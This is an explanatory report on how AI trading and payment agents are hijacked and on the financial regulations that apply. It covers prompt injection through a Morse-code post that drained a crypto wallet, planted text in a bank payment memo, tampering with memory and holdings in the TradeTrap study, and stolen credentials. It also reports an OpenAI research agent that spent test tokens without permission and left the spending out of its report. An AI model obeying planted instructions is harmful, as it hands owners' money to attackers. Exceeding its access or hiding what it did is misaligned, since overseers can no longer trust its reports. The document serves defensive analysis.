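An intruder can take over an agent that trades or pays by breaking into the software around it, as with a warehouse robot, or by leaving an instruction where the agent will read it. The agent already has access to money, whereas an intruder who controls a robot still has to find a way to profit from it.

### The parts of an agent

A typical agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that passes text to and from it. The software gives the model its standing instructions and its memory, which consists of notes saved from earlier sessions. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a price or buys shares. The software runs the tool, returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models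 to outside services.

An attacker can exploit each part of an agent. Text that reaches the model can change the actions it requests. False notes in memory can affect decisions for weeks because the software reloads them in every session. Tools carry out the actions, and Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* points out that a misled agent uses them within the privileges its owner granted, so no alarm goes off. Credentials, the keys and passwords that open an account, also work without the agent, so a thief who copies them doesn't need to mislead the model. If the agent's record of its holdings and cash is wrong, even a sensible trading rule produces the wrong order.

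### What brokers let agents do

Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found that seven of 14 US brokers run their own MCP servers, which let customers connect an outside agent to a live account. All seven launched them in 2026. None allows the agent to withdraw money, but their other rules differ widely.

| Broker | Human approval of each order | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Required, unless the client qualifies to waive it | Without approval, the agent can use only cash moved into a separate partition |
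| Webull | Required on Webull's hosted server, but not with software on the customer's computer | That software starts with caps of $10,000 and 1,000 shares |
| Robinhood | Off by default for outside agents | The agent trades only in a separate account, with no cap on orders |
| Public | Not required once the customer has approved a strategy | A separate account is optional, and customers can't set a cap |
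| tastytrade | Not required; software checks each order | Default cap of $50,000 in buying power |
| Moomoo | Optional | The agent trades in the main account |
| TradeStation | Required | The account's existing permissions apply |

A ban on withdrawals doesn't fully protect the money in an account, because an attacker who controls the account's orders could make it buy a thinly traded stock from them at a high price.

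An agent's read access also matters. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that a connected agent can see the account numbers, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, even though it can trade in only one. In its launch notice, Robinhood (2026) said it does not supervise or audit outside agents. The company also offers agents a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. Customers can choose whether to require their approval for each purchase.

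### TradeTrap

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when someone tampers with one part of a trading agent. They divided the agent into market information, strategy, the record of holdings, and trade execution. They attacked the first three but reported no attack on execution.

Their backtest replayed October 2025 with about 100 large stocks from the Nasdaq-100. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading fees. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one always analyzed, decided and then placed orders. Each run used only one attack. The table shows the total return for the month.

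| What the team falsified | Adaptive, normal | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, normal | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | – | 5.83% |
| Standing instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Past trades in memory | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

In the first attack, the team replaced news about selected stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs without changing the prices. The adaptive agent earned less than half as much as it did with genuine news. At one point it had 77% of its portfolio in a single stock, but the false stories didn't cause this concentration, since it had reached 80% with genuine news. The paper describes the procedural agent's 5.83% as close to its normal return, which doesn't fit its returns of 0.91% and 0.99% in the other tests. The false news may not have hurt that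 agent.

The second attack reversed the positive and negative cues in the agent's standing instructions. The adaptive agent then made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point held almost its whole portfolio in one stock. Real trading fees would have made the result worse. Yan and colleagues call this attack prompt injection, but they rewrote the instructions directly, which an outsider who can only post on social media can't do.

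For the third, they added invented trades to the file that each agent reads at the start of every session. Both agents then based new decisions on those trades.

False current holdings did the most damage because the error repeated itself. Suppose an agent is supposed to hold $g$ shares of a company, but a tampered record always shows a larger number, $r$. The agent sells the difference in every session. If it really started with $h_0$ shares, then after $n$ sessions it has

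$$h_n = h_0 - n(r - g).$$

In an invented example, an agent is meant to hold 10 shares and does hold 10, but it always sees 20, so it sells 10 in each session. After eight sessions it has $10 - 8 \times 10 = -70$ shares, so it has sold 70 borrowed shares that it must buy back later. If the price rises by $20 a share before then, it loses $1,400.

The procedural agent did this in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. Its positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its portfolio. A real broker would normally demand collateral and stop the sales much earlier, so the 61% loss depends on the backtest having no such limit.

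By contrast, the adaptive agent's record always showed zero shares of one stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest holding in a single stock rose from 39% to 63% of its portfolio. The stock's price went up and the agent made more money than usual, so an alarm triggered only by losses would have missed this attack.

In another test, a compromised tool server reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. The agent bought both, then sold everything the next day when the server reported a recovery. On the third day, the agent made no trades and still listed nine Apple shares it had already sold.

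The study covered one month and reports one return per condition, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences. All the attacks except the false news require access to the operator's systems or tools. The results show how much damage a successful intruder could do but not how often intruders succeed.

### Instructions planted in messages and documents

The best-documented theft from an agent with spending power involved two AI systems. Bankr, a crypto trading bot, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In early May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it in a reply, and Bankr treated the reply as an order to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the tokens' value at about $174,000 and quotes the Bankr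 team confirming that a prompt injection caused the transfer.

BeInCrypto reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfer powers. The attacker didn't steal a key. An earlier version of Bankr had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies, but the security firm Zealynx says Bankr's founder confirmed that the safeguard was no longer there. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) attributes the theft to both the encoded prompt injection and excessive agency, giving an AI system more power to act than it needs.

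An ordinary bank payment can carry an instruction to an AI assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a weakness that the researchers' company, Blue41, found while testing the assistant of the Dutch online bank bunq. An attacker could send a customer €0.01 with text that the assistant would later read along with the customer's other transactions. The assistant could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The article doesn't describe a theft.

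Evidence of wider criminal use is weaker. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) cites two active campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden text on websites led agents to make payments. The entry mentions financial losses, but it was written by AI, like the OECD entry that misreported Aviva's fraud figures.

### Stolen credentials

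In August 2025, intruders used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat assistant sold by Salesloft, to copy customer data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce accepted the tokens from anyone who held them, so the intruders didn't have to mislead the assistant. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied data and replaced them all. The intruders took data, but a stolen token for a brokerage account could let a thief place orders in the same way.

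A planted instruction can also lead to stolen credentials. In October 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs used one to get a public agent on Amazon's platform for company agents to reveal its temporary cloud credentials, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The platform's default permissions then let them read, change or delete every other agent in the same account and region, including the agents' memories.

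Attackers can take over an agent by planting instructions in a document or the agent's memory, or by stealing a working key. These attacks need different responses, because changing passwords doesn't remove a planted instruction and a better text filter doesn't stop a thief who already has the key.

### AI models that find software flaws

Intruders used to need considerable skill to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. AI models can now do much of that work. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a beginner who used AI coding agents. *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (Ubergizmo, 2026) reports that criminals used autonomous AI tools to steal the details of 185,000 payment cards from outside payment platforms. These cases show that less skilled people can now carry out large attacks, but they don't measure how much less an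 attack costs.

Faster attacks also make slow repairs more dangerous. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a published fix, and attackers who study the fix need 20 days to build an attack. The bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, even though the bank is no slower than before. (These figures are invented.)

In April 2026 Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that it warned could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called a meeting with the heads of large banks, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. In late May the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix flaws faster, while US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI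 shrinks the clock* (2026).

The ECB wrote to the heads of the largest euro-area banks on 7 July and asked for action plans by 31 October, according to the law firm Linklaters. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) notes that the request also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire to free up staff. ADVISORI's *ECB requires action plan on AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October 2026* describes the postponement as relief in exchange for the plans. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that these models favour attackers in the short to medium term (ESRB).

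The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cyber security and IT at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The action plans are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much banks have changed. Banks also depend on their suppliers to release fixes. In early December, European authorities faced calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies (Clancy, 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*).

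### Which defences have evidence behind them?

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that analyses a portfolio doesn't need a tool that places orders. Excessive permissions made both the Zenity demonstration and the Bankr theft much worse. But narrow permissions don't stop an attacker from misusing the access that remains.

A spending limit caps the loss even when every other defence fails. Like the limits on trades based on unconfirmed news, it has to be enforced outside the model, and Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* argues that the wallet or custody system should do this. A limit on holdings also has to be calculated from correct data. In *TradeTrap*, a limit calculated from the falsified record would have let the procedural agent keep selling.

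The remedy is to check the agent's record against the broker's before each order. Yan and colleagues recommend such checks but didn't test them. Their simulated exchange kept a correct record throughout, so the comparison would have exposed the false holdings immediately. Ren and colleagues rank broker or exchange records above an agent's own account as evidence, but these were among the records that the studies they surveyed kept least often.

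Human approval works best when the person sees the order as the broker received it, because an agent's own summary may repeat the false information that misled it. At tastytrade, each order needs a token that expires after 60 seconds, but the agent can obtain one itself. The token proves only that nobody changed the order after the check. Even a rule that required approval only for large payments or new recipients would have paused the Bankr transfer. These cases don't show how often people approve bad payments.

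Firms also need logs that the agent can't edit, because it may leave payments out of its own reports. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research agent spent test tokens from a wallet without permission while updating a crypto trading app. The tokens had little real value and nobody had hijacked the agent, but it left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

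Ren and colleagues propose a practical test for logs, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone. The records must include the inputs with their arrival times, the versions of the model and prompt, what the agent read from memory, the reason and authorisation for the order, and any human approval. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed. Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with logs. In one test of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

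In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a false headline enters an agent's memory on day 1 and leads it to buy 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. Deleting the headline from the news feed on day 4 would not prevent the second purchase, because the agent has already saved its conclusion. A log of what each decision read from memory would let a reviewer trace the first purchase to the saved conclusion, which the firm could delete before day 5.

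## What do the rules require of firms?

Few of the rules that bind a financial firm today mention attacks on AI. Most are general duties on security, fraud and market conduct. The texts that name adversarial examples or data poisoning are either advisory or not yet applicable. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the EU |
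| Market-manipulation law | Binding | Anyone who trades or spreads information |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems |
| UK model-risk principles | Supervisory expectations since May 2024 | Banks that may use their own models to calculate capital |
| US model-risk guidance | Advice | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
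| NIST classification of attacks | Voluntary | Any organisation |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 15 sets their security requirements. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must give it an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, among other attacks.

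Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but the duty very likely covers it, because an instruction hidden in a loan application is an input designed to make the model err. The duty covers information injection less clearly, because an applicant who forges a payslip that the model reads correctly isn't exploiting a flaw in the model.

Article 15 requires "appropriate" levels of both accuracy and robustness, but adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unmanipulated inputs. Providers therefore face a hard choice about how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Technical standards are supposed to help, since a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard,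 on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities. High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III had to comply from August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027. They include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A system in use before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly.

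Even then, Article 15 will not apply to most of the systems that attackers have targeted so far. Annex III covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car claims or trading. It expressly excludes fraud detection and checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as the selfie check at ABN AMRO.

How the rules apply to robots depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers only AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Collision detection would fit, but software that only shortens a robot's route would not.

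Some parts of the Act already apply. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments left the general start date for transparency duties at 2 August 2026. One of these duties requires makers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Insurers may therefore find more watermarks in customers' pictures.

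### DORA

DORA requires a firm to protect, monitor and test its information technology. This includes AI such as a claims model or trading agent, although DORA doesn't single out AI. Management remains responsible for technology that the firm buys from suppliers.

Most firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Authorities also select some larger firms for threat-led penetration tests, usually every three years, in which testers attack live systems as real attackers would. The law doesn't specifically require tests with altered images or false news, but a bank whose AI agent can make payments would find it hard to justify not testing for prompt injection.

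A firm that suffers a major incident must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The firm must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final one about a month later.

The definition of an incident limits what regulators will learn. An incident must compromise the security of the firm's systems. A hijacked payment agent clearly qualifies, but a forged photograph that the software read correctly probably counts as ordinary fraud. An adversarial example is harder to classify, because the attacker exploited a technical weakness without breaking into anything.

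### Model-risk guidance in the United States and Britain

Model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or people misuse it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the new version sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

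The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing. As a result, if a bank replaces the image classifier it uses to read cheques with a vision-language model, the guidance no longer covers the system, even though the change adds the risk of prompt injection.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The framework rates risk by what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

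The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But examiners may check whether a bank has documented which data and tools an AI agent can use and tested how to suspend it. They may also treat broad permissions as something an attacker can exploit. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes the separate questions and risk tiers used by state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks.

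In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, expects the larger banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff test them and make a senior manager responsible. Its principles don't exclude generative AI. They aren't rules, but they explain how the PRA interprets its binding requirement for effective risk management, so a bank that ignored them could face consequences. The principles don't apply to insurers.

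### NIST's documents and the Treasury's interviews

NIST's classification gives firms a common vocabulary for attacks. The 2025 edition covers evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks, plus misuse of generative AI. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary, but a firm can make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition of its classification, which concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version. FS-ISAC's classification matches threats to parts of a company's system, while NIST's sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and by the stage at which the attack happens.

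Two further NIST projects are meant to turn this vocabulary into security practice. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft on securing AI, using it for defence and countering attackers who use it. The second project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts NIST's standard catalogue of security controls to language models, agents and predictive AI. NIST says it has so far produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. Neither project yet gives a firm a finished checklist for securing its trading agent.

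The US Treasury had studied these problems in a March 2024 report based on 42 interviews with financial firms, technology companies and others. It found a widening gap between large banks, which could build their own AI, and small ones, which depended on suppliers. Large banks also had far more data for training fraud detectors, and firms shared little of it. Interviewees did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. The Treasury suggested a common vocabulary, better sharing of fraud data and "nutrition labels" that would show what data a supplier had used to train a model.

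The report imposed no duties on firms. In February 2026 the Treasury released a shared AI lexicon and a risk-management framework for financial firms, both voluntary. They address the vocabulary problem, but a small bank still can't see how its supplier's model works.

### Spreading false news about a company

Market-manipulation law applies whether a person or an AI model wrote the false report. In the EU and Britain, a person breaks the law by spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about a share's price if they knew or should have known the information was false. The person need not trade or make a profit, and the price need not move. Somebody who publishes an AI-written rumour without checking it can therefore break the law. The Sichuan regulator took a similarly broad view of the soda ash articles.

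American law is narrower in one respect, because under the main securities fraud rule the government must show that the person lied knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly. It doesn't have to prove that any investor relied on the lie. The man who wrote the fake Emulex press release had bet that the company's shares would fall, and in 2001 he received a 44-month prison sentence.

The EU and British rule on false signals doesn't require a human reader, so it covers a false post meant to mislead only other people's trading programs. Britain also makes it a crime to make a misleading statement to induce "another person" to trade. A program isn't a person, but a court would probably treat an order it places as its owner's.

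An American case supports this reading. Michael Coscia placed large futures orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, too fast for most human traders to respond. The orders misled other firms' programs about demand. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

Exploiting a trading program's predictable behaviour may be legal if it involves no deception. In Norway, two day traders worked out that a broker's program changed its prices by the same amount after small trades as after large ones, and they made money from the pattern. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Their trades were real and they had told no lies, whereas a person who invents news of an arrest has clearly lied.

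The look-alike letters that Rizvani and colleagues tested are a harder case, because a headline altered with them is still true and misleads no human reader. A prosecutor could call the alteration a deceptive device, which EU and British law also prohibit if it is likely to affect the price. An attack that only made one small account miss a purchase would not affect the price. Laws against computer misuse or fraud might fit better, though no court seems to have decided such a case.

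### Case one: a forged claim photograph

The Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement. Courts had doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine, since a machine has no beliefs, and the Act settled the point. If a claimant in England sends an insurer an AI-generated picture of a crushed bumper and the software pays £800, the claimant has committed fraud even if no employee saw the picture.

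The insurer has a general duty to control its fraud risk, but no rule requires it to use an image detector. Another rule requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer that refused every claim its detector flagged would probably break this rule if most of the flagged pictures were genuine.

A UK insurer must tell the Financial Conduct Authority about a significant fraud against the company. A single claim with a faked photo of a damaged bumper wouldn't qualify, but fraud by a group that had found a reliable way to fool the insurer's software might. Many US states go further and require insurers to report suspected fraud to a state office.

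The insurer can refuse a fraudulent claim, recover what it has paid and cancel the policy. If it can't find the claimant or never notices the fraud, it bears the loss, and honest customers may eventually pay through higher premiums.

### Case two: a false headline

EU rules on algorithmic trading require an investment firm to test its trading program, monitor it in real time, limit the size and price of its orders and be able to cancel them all at once. The rules don't require the firm to verify the news the program trades on, so the program could still sell after a false report of an arrest. A private investor who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account has no such duties. In the United States, the broker must check orders against preset limits before they reach the exchange, but a $16,000 purchase that the customer can afford would normally pass.

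In the EU, firms that arrange or carry out trades must report orders that look like manipulation. They might notice, for example, that someone bet against a company just before a false story about it appeared. A firm whose program was misled by the story usually has nothing to report under DORA, unless an intruder tampered with its news feed.

That firm also bears its own loss. Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, but they do not normally cancel a trade at the market price because a story was false. The firm can sue the story's author if it can identify the author and the author has money. It can rarely sue the social network in the United States, where the law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post.

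### Case three: a hacked robot

In the last case, an intruder breaks into a warehouse robot in the EU through a flaw in its Bluetooth software, changes its stock counts and makes it hit an employee. Carmakers need type approval under UN R155 before they can sell a vehicle, but the robot's maker needs no equivalent approval. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the maker has had 24 hours since September 2026 to report a flaw once it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. From December 2027, it will also have to design products securely and provide security updates. New machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, also require protection against tampering that could make a machine dangerous.

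The warehouse operator must provide a safe workplace, whatever the maker does. Its reporting duties depend on its business. Medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as food distribution and parcel delivery have 24 hours to give a first warning of a significant incident. If the intruder watched staff through the cameras, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. A US bank with a hacked machine would have 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious breach, under a rule that Pape describes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026).

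The employee may have a claim against the maker as well as the employer. An EU directive extends strict product liability to software and AI in products sold after 9 December 2026. The employee would have to show that the robot was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Weak security can count as a defect. A hacker's part in causing the injury doesn't reduce the maker's liability.

The company can't use this directive to recover its own losses, such as £5,500 spent on unnecessary filters. It has to rely on its contract with the maker or on insurance. Insurance may not cover them, since standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI, according to a report cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

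### Does adversarial testing need new rules?

Some US officials want Congress or the regulators to go further. State attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, as Pape reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators are also doing more to contain AI risks, according to six people cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

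A good technical argument for a testing rule is that ordinary validation measures how often a model is right on typical data, and a model can do very well on that test even if an attacker can mislead it most of the time. Buyers also can't easily test a supplier's system themselves, but a rule could make the supplier show its results.

Opponents answer that the duties already exist. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use tools they already have. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that general expectations on risk management still apply to generative AI and that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. In Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the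 AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and most of the 2026 changes cosmetic.

A badly written testing rule could also do harm. If it set a fixed list of attacks, suppliers would prepare for that list and could remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A limit on the share of attacks that succeed would mean little unless the rule also specified how many attempts the tester makes.

A specific rule is easier to justify for agents that can pay or trade than for image classifiers. Criminals have already used prompt injection to take money from an agent, while there is no public record of a loss from an adversarial photograph. Regulators could start with these agents, using existing powers to ask firms for tests in which the attacker knows the defences and for new tests whenever the model or its tools change. DORA's testing duties allow for such tests, but the American guidance doesn't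 require banks to run them.

A rule on reporting may be more necessary than a rule on testing. Insurers could record in their fraud returns whether a claimant used an edited photograph, a fully generated one or an adversarial one, in which pixel changes are calculated to mislead a model. This would take some staff time, but regulators could then find out whether adversarial images cause any losses before requiring every insurer to defend against them.
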